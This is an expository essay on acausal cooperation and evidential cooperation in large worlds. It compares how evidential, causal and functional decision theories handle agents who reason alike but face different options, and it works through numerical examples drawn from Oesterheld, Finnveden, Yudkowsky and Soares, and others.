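# Acausal cooperation between agents who face different options

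## Cooperating with someone you cannot affect

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who cannot observe, contact or influence one another. Each agent helps because the two reason alike, so its own decision to help is evidence that the other will decide to help too. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The standard examples give both agents the same choice, which makes it clear what "deciding alike" means. Agents in distant places will seldom face the same choice, and it is an open question how much of the argument still applies when they don't.

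### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma two players choose once, separately, whether to "cooperate" or "defect". Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version in which an agent plays against a perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, and they know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's own winnings are:

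| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Her act has no effect on her twin, so she assigns some probability p to the twin's cooperating and holds it fixed while she compares her options. Cooperating is then worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so defecting is better by $1,000 whatever the value of p. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

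Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. The agent's choice is evidence about her twin's, so the probability that the twin cooperates can differ between her two options. If the twin is an exact copy, she can expect $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects, so she cooperates. With an inexact copy that matches her choice with probability q, the expected value of cooperating is q × $1,000,000 and that of defecting is (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so cooperating is better if q is above 0.5005. The threshold is that low only because the $1,000 she gains by defecting is so small compared with the $1,000,000 she receives if the twin cooperates.

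Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduce in the same paper, is the rule of choosing as if you were setting your decision function's output everywhere that function runs. A decision function takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and an FDT agent thinks of herself and her twin in much the same way. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes her as taking the twin's policy to follow logically from her own. So she compares the world where the function returns "cooperate" for both of them with the world where it returns "defect" for both, and cooperates.

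EDT and FDT agree in the twin case for different reasons, and they can disagree in other cases. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself does no harm. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an EDT agent gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, whereas an FDT agent smokes, because a lesion does not run anyone's decision function. Defenders of EDT dispute this claim about EDT.

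### Hofstadter's letter

A second form of the argument for cooperating appeals to rationality instead of copies. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes writing to twenty friends to ask each for a single "C" or "D", which he would use as that person's move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. If everyone sent C, each would get $57; if everyone sent D, each would get $19; a lone defector would get $95. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning can determine the right choice, everyone who reasons well will make the same choice, just as two schoolchildren in different counties both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Perfect reasoners will therefore either all send C or all send D, and they each get more if they all send C. He called people who cooperate for this reason superrational, and the idea became known as superrationality.

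*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) recasts the experiment as a donation game, which makes the calculations easier. There are again 20 players who cannot communicate. A player who cooperates by sending C adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19. A player who defects by sending D adds $5 to their own. If k of the others cooperate, C yields 2k dollars and D yields 2k + 5, so defecting always yields $5 more. But each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if all cooperate and only $5 if all defect. A player does best by defecting alone, which yields $43, and worst by cooperating alone, which yields nothing.

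Hofstadter appealed to common rationality, but Oesterheld relies mostly on similarity between the players' ways of deciding, partly because no authority outside a thought experiment can vouch for everyone's rationality. Similarity comes in degrees, and the players' choices will still correlate strongly if their differences don't affect their reasoning. For example, one player may have forgotten a childhood memory that another still has, or received the letter in a different typeface.

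Players also cannot exempt themselves. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis favors that policy because he wants to profit from everyone else's cooperation, and the same wish would lead another player, Dana, to a policy that exempts Dana. If Dennis acts on his policy, he should therefore expect a good deal of defection. The two policies are worded differently but still correspond, because they come from the same reasoning with each player's own name and interests filled in. That substitution is easy to make in a symmetric game.

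Few people reason this way in practice. Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, and of the six, at least one had flipped a coin and another did not want to go on record as a defector. Most philosophers have not been persuaded either. The twin case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that you would leave a visible $1,000 behind. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% would take both boxes, as CDT recommends, and about 20% would take only the closed one. Experiments cannot settle the disagreement. If an agent cooperates with her copy and collects the million, a defender of CDT can reply that the copy was going to cooperate anyway and that she passed up $1,000. Everything that follows assumes that cooperating with a close enough copy is right,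 so anyone who finds that reply convincing has no reason to read further.

### From twenty players to a very large universe

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality has much use on Earth, because people are not near-copies of one another and usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choice provides. He proposes applying it where there are vastly more agents. Several theories in physics and cosmology imply a universe, or a set of universes, far larger than the part anyone can observe. The simplest is that space is infinite. A universe of that size would probably contain many civilisations that can never exchange a signal, and some of their members would think about problems like this one much as people here do. With so many agents, even weak correlations add up. If cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, the expected number of cooperators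 rises by ten million.

Oesterheld called the proposal multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), but it is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) reduces it to the premises that the universe contains agents so similar to humans that human choices are evidence about theirs, and that some of these agents have different goals, which leaves room for gains from trade. One source of such gains is diminishing returns. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with very little left. She can remove a bit more, which is worth 1 unit to her, or build a happy, artistic, inquisitive society, which is worth nothing to her and 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. (He assumes for the moment that units of value are comparable between agents, which is a large assumption.)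 Far away, another agent cares mainly about art and interesting things, and her world already has plenty of both but also a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If her figures mirror the first agent's, each gives up 1 and receives 100 if they help each other, and each keeps her 1 if neither helps.

So under ECL, an agent should stop working exclusively for its own values and help the values of other such cooperators wherever it can do so without giving up much. An introduction from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with reducing suffering, explains this through comparative advantage. According to CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, an agent should set aside its own highest priority and do whatever it is best placed to do among all the things that the cooperating value systems favour. It helps whomever it can benefit most and expects that whoever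 is best placed to benefit its values is doing the same, so the agent it helps need not be the one that helps it.

An agent can gain from ECL only if it cares about outcomes in places it will never see, as someone does who thinks suffering is bad wherever it occurs. Someone who wants only money in his own bank account gains nothing, because no act in another galaxy can put money there. Evidence that distant cooperators have become more generous therefore gives him no reason to make sacrifices himself. Oesterheld concedes that many people seem to care much more about near events than distant ones. For example, they would rescue a child from a pond next to them but give rather little to charities abroad. Cooperators must also be able to form some idea of what the others value and act on it.

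The most doubted premise is that agents with different values decide in similar ways. If an agent's choices correlate only with those of its near-copies, those agents mostly share its values, and there is little to trade. Oesterheld thinks this worry is overdone. A decision theory is a method for pursuing any goals, and he points to people who agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory but disagree deeply about values. Such examples show that agents can share methods without sharing values, but not that they do so often or closely enough. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making on which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values, and doubts that ECL gives humans any practical guidance. CLR, where researchers did a good part of the work on the subject,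 no longer lists ECL among its research priorities, according to its *Overview*.

### How ECL differs from acausal trade

People often confuse ECL with acausal trade, which also links agents who never interact but works differently. In acausal trade, each agent has a model of the other, such as a copy of its source code, and cooperates if and only if the other does. This creates a loop, because the first agent has to work out what the second will do, which depends on what the first will do, and so on. Oesterheld notes that researchers have found ways out of the loop for some programs that can read each other's code.

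In ECL, an agent uses its own decision as its evidence about everyone who decides in a similar way, without modelling a particular partner or attaching conditions. Oesterheld regards this as a special case of acausal trade in which the correlation already exists. He thinks it is much easier to apply, since humans can attempt it without being able to simulate anyone. However, CLR points out that the agent has to assume its decision is informative about agents who reason alike but want other things, not just about identical copies in identical surroundings. CLR's post calls this "far from a trivial assumption".

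### When the options differ

Differences between two agents' options can affect their decisions, but some other differences between their situations are harmless. For example, if one agent must decide whether to press a red button and the other whether to press a blue one, and the buttons do the same thing, the colour is very unlikely to affect either decision.

Suppose an agent, A, cares about relieving suffering and has money to give away. She can spend it on relieving suffering or on art. Another agent, B, lives far away, reasons very much as A does, and cares about art. B has no money to give and can decide only how to use a factory, which could make paints and instruments, medicines, or some of each, or stand idle.

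Suppose A funds art for B's sake. In the donation game, her choice would have been evidence that the others were sending the letter C. Here it is hard to say what her choice is evidence of, because funding art is not in B's option set (the actions open to B), so "do the same as me" has no obvious meaning for B. If "the same" means favouring art, B makes paints and instruments, which B wanted to do anyway, and A gains nothing from her gift. If it means helping the other agent's values, B makes medicines, but it is still unclear how many. If A gave a tenth of her budget, the equivalent for B could be a tenth of the factory's output, or whatever change is as large a sacrifice for B as the gift was for A. All of these are fair descriptions of what A did. Her gift makes sense for her only if it raises the probability that B makes medicines by enough to make up for what she gave up.

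Researchers recognised this difficulty from the start. Oesterheld writes that even when agents know their decision algorithms are very similar or identical, asymmetries between them make it hard to say what one agent's choice implies about another's. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* lists many such asymmetries, including differences in resources, expertise and how easy a value system is to benefit. It says that whether agents who differ in these ways are still in "relevantly similar" situations depends on how abstractly they see the decision. A's choice between art and the relief of suffering has little in common with B's choice, but A and B may face the same problem if both describe it as a choice about whether to help agents with other values.

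## How evidential decision theory relates unlike choices

Under EDT, A asks what she would expect of the world, including B's factory, if she learned that she had funded art. She does not have to decide which of B's acts counts as the same as hers. EDT evaluates an act by what it is evidence for, whereas CDT evaluates it by what it causes. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates the difference with a Rolex. Learning that you own one is good evidence that you are rich, because mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes you poorer.

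### A difference between two probabilities

Write a for an act open to A and b for an act open to B. A's acausal influence on B, written c(AB), is the amount by which A's doing a raises the probability that B does b, by A's own lights:

c(AB) = P(B does b | A does a) − P(B does b | A does not do a)

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* defines influence in almost the same way, but compares a with one particular alternative. Both probabilities make sense for any pair of events, so a can be a donation and b a production run. The agents can also have different numbers of options. If A has two and B has twelve, A can calculate its influence on each of the twelve. These influences add up to zero, since anything that makes one of B's options more likely makes the others less likely in total.

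An analogous action is then any option of B's that has a positive figure. A infers the analogy from her beliefs and does not need to settle it beforehand. If she can't tell whether B would match her gift with a tenth of the factory's output or with an equally painful sacrifice, she gives each some probability and takes the average. This only moves the difficulty to finding grounds for those probabilities.

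Suppose A and B have one relevant thing in common. Call it Z: reasoners of their type find the case for cooperating convincing. A does not yet know whether Z is true and gives it a probability of 0.5. She believes the following about what each of them will do:

| | If Z is true | If Z is false |
|---|---|---|
| **A funds art (a2)** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **B makes medicines (b2)** | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Nothing else links the two choices. If A funds art, Bayes' theorem raises her probability for Z from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that B makes medicines is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If A does not fund art, Z falls to 0.1 and the probability that B makes medicines is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Her influence on B is the difference, 0.56. The same figure comes from multiplying two gaps:

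c(AB) = [P(Z | a2) − P(Z | not a2)] × [P(b2 | Z) − P(b2 | not Z)] = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The first bracket measures how much evidence A's act gives her about Z, and the second measures how much Z matters to B's choice. Neither compares a2 with b2, so the same numbers would give the same answer if B were casting a vote instead of running a factory.

Now suppose A loves gallery openings and would fund art with probability 0.8 even if Z were false. B is the same as before, but A's gift is now only weak evidence about Z. The probability that B makes medicines is 0.47 if A gives and 0.33 if she doesn't, so her influence drops to about 0.14. If A already knows that Z is true, B makes medicines with probability 0.8 whatever A does, so her influence is zero.

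Influence can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. With the original numbers, B's influence on A is 0.57, almost the same as A's on B. In the gallery version, B's influence is only 0.07, about half of A's influence on B, because A will probably fund art whatever B's choice indicates about Z.

In principle the figure could be negative, so that A's generosity would make B's less likely, but Oesterheld thinks this is rare. If you believed that 0.1% of the agents who have thought about ECL cooperate, and then learned that one of them, picked at random, does, you would raise your estimate slightly. A large group also can't consist mainly of opposites, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Both arguments assume that every agent's options are already sorted into cooperating and not cooperating, and when the options differ,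 someone has to do that sorting first.

### Why the reasons matter

In the example, A's choice was informative because the same reason could move both agents. Oesterheld doubts that there is a simple rule for how choices in different situations correlate, but he thinks people judge such correlations well every day. Suppose you see Anna, who has hurt her right arm, bandage it with her left hand and call a doctor. A few days later Bob hurts his left arm. You would expect him to bandage his left arm with his right hand, not to bandage his right arm as Anna did, because you know why she bandaged hers. Anna can reason in the same way about herself. She is bandaging her arm to stop the bleeding, so her act gives her no evidence that people tend to put bandages on things.

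Oesterheld's general principle is that if you do something only because of some reason X, your act is no evidence of what agents who do not know or care about X will do. The second bracket in the formula is then zero. This applies to superrational reasons too. If you cooperate for superrational reasons in the donation game against 19 people who mock superrationality, your cooperation is no evidence that they will cooperate.

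The principle partly settles how many medicines A should expect. If A funds art because each dollar is worth far more to B than it costs her, her gift is evidence that B will make medicines as long as each dollar B spends on them is worth far more to A than it costs B. If she gives a tenth of her budget because people around her tithe, her gift is at most evidence about agents with a similar custom, and B may have no such custom. The reason that actually moves her determines what her gift is evidence of. She can't get more medicines by choosing a more favourable description of her gift, just as Dennis couldn't exempt himself from cooperating by wording his policy cleverly.

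People seldom act for a single reason. In the gallery version, A may make a gift partly because she enjoys it, and an act she would probably have chosen anyway is weak evidence of anything. So the gifts she would most enjoy making, which also require the least sacrifice from her, give her the least evidence about B.

### What an agent knows about herself

A's influence vanished when she already knew Z. Philosophers call this screening off, and some have used it to defend EDT in medical cases like the smoking lesion. Oesterheld discusses another that Yudkowsky invented. A gene called CGTA makes people want to chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum actually protects against the abscesses:

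| | Carriers of the gene | Non-carriers |
|---|---|---|
| **Chew gum** | 89% die | 8% die |
| **Don't chew gum** | 99% die | 11% die |

Everyone is better off chewing the gum. But most chewers carry the harmful gene, so an EDT agent who treats her own chewing as evidence that she carries it would refuse the gum, even though it might save her.

The "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed, is that a sensible EDT agent would not regard it as bad news. The gene can affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires, for instance by giving her a craving. Once she has noticed the craving she has learned all that it can tell her about the gene, and going on to chew adds nothing. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts the argument in symbols. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires and C the common cause:

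If P(act | T and C) = P(act | T and not C), then P(C | T and act) = P(C | T and no act).

The tickle defense takes its name from a thought experiment in which the agent's little finger tickles if and only if Newcomb's predictor has put the million in the box. An agent who feels the tickle does not need her own choice as evidence of whether the money is there.

Oesterheld makes a related point about the gum. The people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it, whereas the agent has read the study and is applying EDT to it. Her decision has a different explanation from theirs, so it gives her no evidence about the gene. Similarly, wet grass is no evidence of rain if you know the sprinkler was on.

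This defence is awkward for anyone who wants to cooperate acausally. Khan explains that on Eells's reasoning an EDT agent who knows her own beliefs and desires takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the parallel argument seems to lead her to defect against her copy. Simon Huttegger later developed a version that does not assume full self-knowledge from the start. As the agent deliberates, she moves towards whichever option looks better and learns from her own leaning, until her act is no longer evidence about what the boxes contain. Khan shows that in Newcomb's problem this process leads to two-boxing however the details are filled in. The process has no such fixed result in problems where each option looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it.

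A defender of EDT who wants to chew the gum and also cooperate with the twin has to explain why self-knowledge removes one correlation but not the other. The most promising explanation starts from Eells's assumption, which Khan points out, that the common cause does not affect the choice by changing the agent's decision rule. That is reasonable for a gene that causes cravings, but the decision rule is what A and B are supposed to share. A can know all her beliefs and desires without yet knowing what she will conclude from them, just as a schoolchild can know the numbers and the method of long division before she knows the answer. When A reaches her conclusion, it therefore gives her new evidence about B as well.

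She eventually finishes, though. Suppose she concludes that the case for cooperating is convincing. She then knows Z, so by the earlier calculation her influence is zero, and the argument that convinced her no longer gives her a reason to act.

This result depends on A and B having nothing relevant in common besides Z. Stern notes in *The Chances of Choices* that self-knowledge does not screen off the correlation if Newcomb's predictor tracks both people's inclinations and whether they follow through on them. A and B could likewise resemble each other in whether they act on what convinces them. Suppose that, given Z, the probability that reasoners of their type are resolute is 0.8. If they are, A is certain to fund art and B makes medicines with probability 0.95. If they aren't, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2. Averaged over both possibilities, these figures still come to 0.9 and 0.8, as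 in the first table. Yet if A knows Z and funds art, the probability that B makes medicines is 0.87, and if she knows Z and doesn't fund art, it is 0.2, so her influence is 0.67. She would lose this influence too if she learned whether she was resolute, so she keeps some influence only while she can't fully predict her own choice.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defines Newcomb's problem so that the predictor must be equally reliable given everything the participant knows, including a first inclination to take one box. He argues that a real predictor using ordinary statistical patterns could meet this condition, at least if near-perfect accuracy isn't required. Even if the correlation holds given this self-knowledge, he recommends taking both boxes and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks CDT is right about both.

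Stern examines a more drastic way of breaking the link, which Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed. They treat a genuine choice as an intervention, meaning an act with no causes among the other factors under consideration. If A thinks of her gift in this way, it gives her no evidence about Z, and B makes medicines with probability 0.45 whether she gives or not. She can still maximise conditional expected value, as EDT requires, and will usually reach CDT's recommendations. Stern concedes that someone facing a reliable predictor has no grounds for thinking she is the exception whose choice nothing influences. The proposal's defenders can reply that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, so she should decide as if hers were one, which makes the dispute between EDT and CDT a dispute about what a choice is.

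### What an agent knows about the others

Information about the other players can also remove the reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a player in the donation game who takes her postcard, marked C, to the post office. A postal worker who predicts the players almost perfectly tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect and one will cooperate, and hands back the card in case she wants to change it. His prediction is much better evidence about the others than her own choice is, so she now expects one other cooperator whatever she does. She therefore expects to get $2 if she cooperates and $7 if she defects.

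Her choice would be the same if he had told her that all 19 were cooperating, because defecting would still earn her $5 more. Nearly all the players defect because he has been telling each of them about the others. Each player gains by using the information, but they would all have been richer if nobody had received it. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power" and thinks players should commit to cooperating before they reach the post office. Finnveden similarly lists harm to correlated agents as one reason an EDT agent might avoid information. A player who refuses to listen has evidence that others like her refuse too.

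A well-known experiment has some resemblance to this story. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky report that many people compete in a prisoner's dilemma when they know what the other player has done, whichever it was, but cooperate when they don't know. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, give the design and the rates. Participants played a series of one-shot games, and the experimenters said that each was against a different student. The participants cooperated in:

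- 3% of games when they knew that the other player had defected
- 16% when they knew that the other player had cooperated
- 37% when they did not know

Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the effect again by asking players what they expected of each other, and also found it in an asymmetric version of the prisoner's dilemma.

One would expect these results if some people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's until they learn what the other player chose. A wish to repay kindness would not explain them, because people would then have cooperated most when they knew that the other player had cooperated. Shafir and Tversky's explanation is that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility in turn. Nasu and Maruyama prove that a simple model, in which participants differ in how strongly they expect the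 other to defect, can reproduce any three rates between 0 and 100%, so the rates alone can't show why people cooperated. Even when participants didn't know the other player's choice, they defected in 63% of games, so evidential reasoning can't have been very common or very persuasive.

### Whose probabilities count

All the figures for A and B were A's own beliefs. Under EDT, each agent decides using her own probabilities, so B would use B's rather than these. Oesterheld points out that correlations between decisions make sense only as degrees of belief. If you watched two similar agents make the same choice a thousand times, the record would contain no correlation, because neither agent's choice ever varied.

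It is less clear whether beliefs of this kind can be correct. Suppose A thinks B will make medicines with probability 0.73 if A funds art and 0.17 if A doesn't, and A then funds art. B's actual choice gives some evidence about the 0.73, but nothing will ever test the 0.17. Many counterfactual questions can at least be approached by calculation, as when a physicist works out how a planet would move if gravity were weaker. But if A's way of deciding is a fixed algorithm, its output is a mathematical fact, and a world in which it returns something else is as impossible as one in which 507 divided by 13 is 40. No calculation determines what B would do in that world.

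An agent learns to predict things by keeping the rules of thumb that work, and she uses the same rules to think about options she won't take. She gets some feedback on this, since she does take one of the options she considered, but it is much weaker than the feedback on ordinary predictions. Different agents may therefore settle on different rules, and two agents could agree about everything that anyone can check and still disagree about how closely their choices correlate.

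Suppose A and B both end up with rules under which their correlation is weak. Each keeps to its own values, so neither learns whether a gift from one would have come with a gift from the other, and they can keep missing the same gains without discovering a mistake. Something like this can happen to logical inductors, idealised reasoners that learn to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. With unlucky starting assumptions, they may never cooperate, even as their beliefs about checkable mathematics become arbitrarily accurate. Occasionally trying the other option at random could get them out of this pattern, but it could also disrupt pairs that already cooperate.

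Oesterheld is more optimistic that there is a right answer. He compares the problem with identifying the maxim of an act, the principle that Kant tells us to test by asking whether everyone could act on it. An act may have no uniquely correct maxim, but he thinks a correct account of how to form beliefs and make decisions should determine how one's choices correlate with other people's. He adds that such an account probably depends on priors, the beliefs an agent starts with before any evidence. That seems to leave room for the disagreement unless capable reasoners also converge on their priors, and it is hard to see why they would.

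The question is a practical one for people who have to act together. Suppose two members of a group are considering a sacrifice for the sake of a distant agent. One thinks it would be strong evidence that the agent will do something for them, and the other thinks it would be very weak evidence. They have several ways to proceed:

- They can look for another act whose evidential value they agree about.
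- They can average their probabilities.
- They can test the rules of thumb behind the probabilities on questions with checkable answers, and give more weight to whoever predicts better.
- They can pool all their rules and observations from the beginning, as if they were a single reasoner, so that the rules compete directly. This is more thorough but takes far more computation.

Testing or pooling the rules seems better than averaging them, since it uses more of what the two people know. It assumes that rules that do well on checkable questions also do well on the others. With enough study, though, the two people might work out what the distant agent does, and their sacrifice would then give them no further evidence about it. A and B also can't exchange messages, so they can't pool anything, and each could only guess what pooling would have produced.

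### When evidence about a correlation is worth paying for

An agent who is unsure how much influence she has may be able to find out more. Finnveden considers two players, Alice and Bob, who can each pay $1 to send the other $3. A cheap test will show whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1. At 0.5, paying $1 brings Alice an expected $1.50, and at 0.1 it brings her 30 cents. If both results are equally likely, she loses 10 cents on average by paying without the test. If she takes the test and pays only when the result is 0.5, she gains 25 cents on average, minus the cost of the test. Bob is in the same position, so both take the test.

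Alice and Bob can profit from disagreeing about the test. If Alice thinks it will probably show the lower figure and Bob thinks the odds are even, they can instead arrange for Bob to pay when it shows the lower figure. Alice then expects more than before, and Bob expects the same. They are in effect betting on the result, and Finnveden suspects this requires different priors, not just different evidence.

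Influence can also run in only one direction. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are in a circle, with Bob on Alice's left and Carol on her right. If each has already seen what the person on their right did, their own choice is weak evidence about that person's choice but may be strong evidence about the choice of the person on their left. In Finnveden's example, Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob on Carol, and Carol on Alice, with no influence in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others.

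Alice sends money to Carol, whom she can't influence, because doing so is evidence that Bob will take the analogous action and send money to Alice. Sending money to Bob would instead be evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which doesn't help Alice. Finnveden argues that, in general, an EDT agent has reason to help those who think they can influence her. For the help to come back to her, the chain of agents must form a loop or go on forever.

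Now let each player, for 10 cents a time, find out whether any one of these influences is really 1 or 0, with even odds on each. Alice's expected results under three policies are:

| Alice's policy | She pays | She receives | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Carol without any test | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay Carol only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Pay Carol only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

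Alice does better to base her payment on whether Carol can influence her than on whether she can influence Bob, even though influencing Bob is her only reason for paying. If she pays only when she can influence Bob, her influence leads him to pay only when he can influence Carol, and half the time he can't. If she pays only when Carol can influence her, her influence leads Bob to pay only when Alice can influence him, so he pays whenever her policy influences his. On this analysis, an EDT agent should investigate who can influence her, and should care about whom she can influence only to the extent that the two are correlated. Finnveden calls the conclusion "quite wild" and remains puzzled by it.

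Some evidence destroys influence instead of measuring it. Alice should not use her own decision when she estimates Carol's influence on her, for example, because once that decision is fixed, nothing Carol does can make it more or less likely. Finnveden shows that evidence is safe in this respect if the influencing agent's act gives no hint of how the evidence will turn out. For A and B, if a result e is equally likely whether or not A does a, then

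c(AB) = Σ P(e) × c(AB given e),

where the sum runs over the possible results. Any one result may raise or lower A's influence, but on average it stays the same.

Learning Z did not meet this condition. A's choice to fund art raised the probability of Z from 0.1 to 0.9, and learning whether Z was true reduced her influence from 0.56 to zero either way. But her choice usually gives her no evidence about whether B uses an algorithm like hers. She therefore loses influence by learning what agents like the two of them do, but not by learning how similar she and B are.

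The same condition applies when the test would show A what she would conclude after more reflection. She might know everything she will ever know about both algorithms and still be unsure what conditional probabilities to draw from it. Finnveden thinks this case can have the same formal structure as learning which algorithm B uses, but he expects trouble because Bayesian methods handle uncertainty about logic badly and uncertainty about philosophy not at all.

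## How functional decision theory relates unlike choices

Under FDT, A imagines her decision function returning a different act, changes everything that depends on the function's output to match, and keeps the rest of the world as it was. Her correlation with B can therefore give her a reason to fund art only if B's choice is among the things that change, however confident she is that the two of them will choose alike.

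### What an FDT agent supposes

Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT, CDT and FDT in the same form. Let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent observes, P her beliefs and G a graph of which things depend on which. Each theory tells her to choose the act a that makes one of these expected values highest:

- EDT: E(V | she observes x and does a)
- CDT: E(V | she observes x, do(she does a))
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

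The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates the variables downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. A CDT agent applies it to her physical act, while an FDT agent applies it to the output of her decision function. The FDT agent therefore chooses the act that has the highest expected value when she supposes that her function, given this input, returns it.

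Her graph therefore has to show what depends on the function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it is also called "logical dependence". Two systems that compute the same function both depend on its output, like two calculators that both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 unless a cosmic ray disrupts one of them. The calculators need no common history, and could even have been built on opposite sides of the universe by species that discovered arithmetic independently. This makes the idea attractive for agents like A and B. But mere resemblance isn't enough. A pink calculator in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner of a pink one in Paris had bought a green one instead.

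An FDT agent treats the gene in the chewing-gum case like the pink casing. Unlike an EDT agent who refuses the gum, she gives the gene the same probability p whether she supposes that she chews or doesn't. With the death rates given earlier, chewing lowers her risk by 0.10p + 0.03(1 − p), which is positive for any p. She would also ignore a correlation with B if it existed only because they both carried a gene for generosity.

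### Two calculators with different sums

A's input, x, is her wish to relieve suffering and the money she can give away, while B's input, y, is a factory and a love of art. Even if A and B run exactly the same function, it isn't obvious that A can infer anything about its output for y by supposing that it returns "fund art" for x.

Suppose one calculator adds 6288 and 1048 while another adds 6288 and 1049. The answers are related, since the second is one more than the first, but they aren't equal. Now suppose that 6288 + 1048 came to 7346. What the second calculator would show depends on what else about arithmetic has changed:

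| What is different | 6288 + 1048 | 6288 + 1049 | 21 + 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7336 | 7337 | 56 |
| Only the answer to the first sum | 7346 | 7337 | 56 |
| The step 8 + 4 + 1, which now makes 14 | 7346 | 7347 | 56 |
| Every sum, which is now ten higher | 7346 | 7347 | 66 |

Both long sums use the step 8 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, but 21 + 35 doesn't. The supposition that 6288 + 1048 = 7346 is true in each of the last three rows, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. Likewise, "my function returns 'fund art' for x" does not determine what it returns for y.

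Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their rule works only if someone supplies a graph of the dependencies, and that nobody knows how to derive one from observation and experiment. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Their worked cases don't settle whether an agent's outputs for different inputs are independent. In one, an agent sees that a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a box, and has to decide whether to take a further $1,000 as well. She supposes different outputs for the input "the box is full" and leaves her output for "the box is empty" at a fixed probability q. This treats the two outputs as independent, but her choice doesn't depend on that assumption. On their figures, leaving the $1,000 is worth about $990,000 and taking it about $10,000, and q can't add more than $990 to either, so she would still leave the $1,000 if the two outputs moved together.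 The assumption decides A's choice, however, because everything she could gain from funding art comes through B's output for y.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises the same question as an objection. If FDT returns one act for problem P and another for problem P′, can an agent who supposes a different output for P hold the output for P′ fixed? If she can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in a different problem. Acausal cooperation between unlike agents requires exactly this. A funds art, which she doesn't want, because of what the same function would do with B's factory.

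### If only identical inputs count

On the strictest view, two runs depend on each other only if they are runs of the same function on the same input. This view fits the theory's notation best. In their version of the smoking lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent who values smoking at $1,000 and an agent who slightly dislikes it as running two separate functions. When the first agent supposes different outputs for her own function, she holds the other function's output fixed.

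A then has no influence on B, and describing her gift differently can't change that. Agents' goals are part of the function's input, so any agent with exactly A's input has A's goals. FDT would therefore link her only to agents who share her goals, and she has little to trade with them.

In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kollin (2022) argues that functional decision theory recommends defecting even against a near-copy. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will almost never use the same shortcuts and estimates, so strictly speaking they run different functions. In Kollin's model, both agents' methods depend on the ideal theory, but intervening on the output of one agent's method doesn't change the output of the other's.

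The effect is easy to see with numbers. Suppose two agents in the twin prisoner's dilemma each do what the ideal theory recommends with probability 0.9, independently of each other, and think it equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. If one of them cooperates, the probability that the other does is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and if she defects it is 0.18. With the prizes from the first section, she can compare her options by conditional probability or by the "do" operator:

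| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional probability** | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| **"Do" applied to her own method** | $500,000 | $501,000 |

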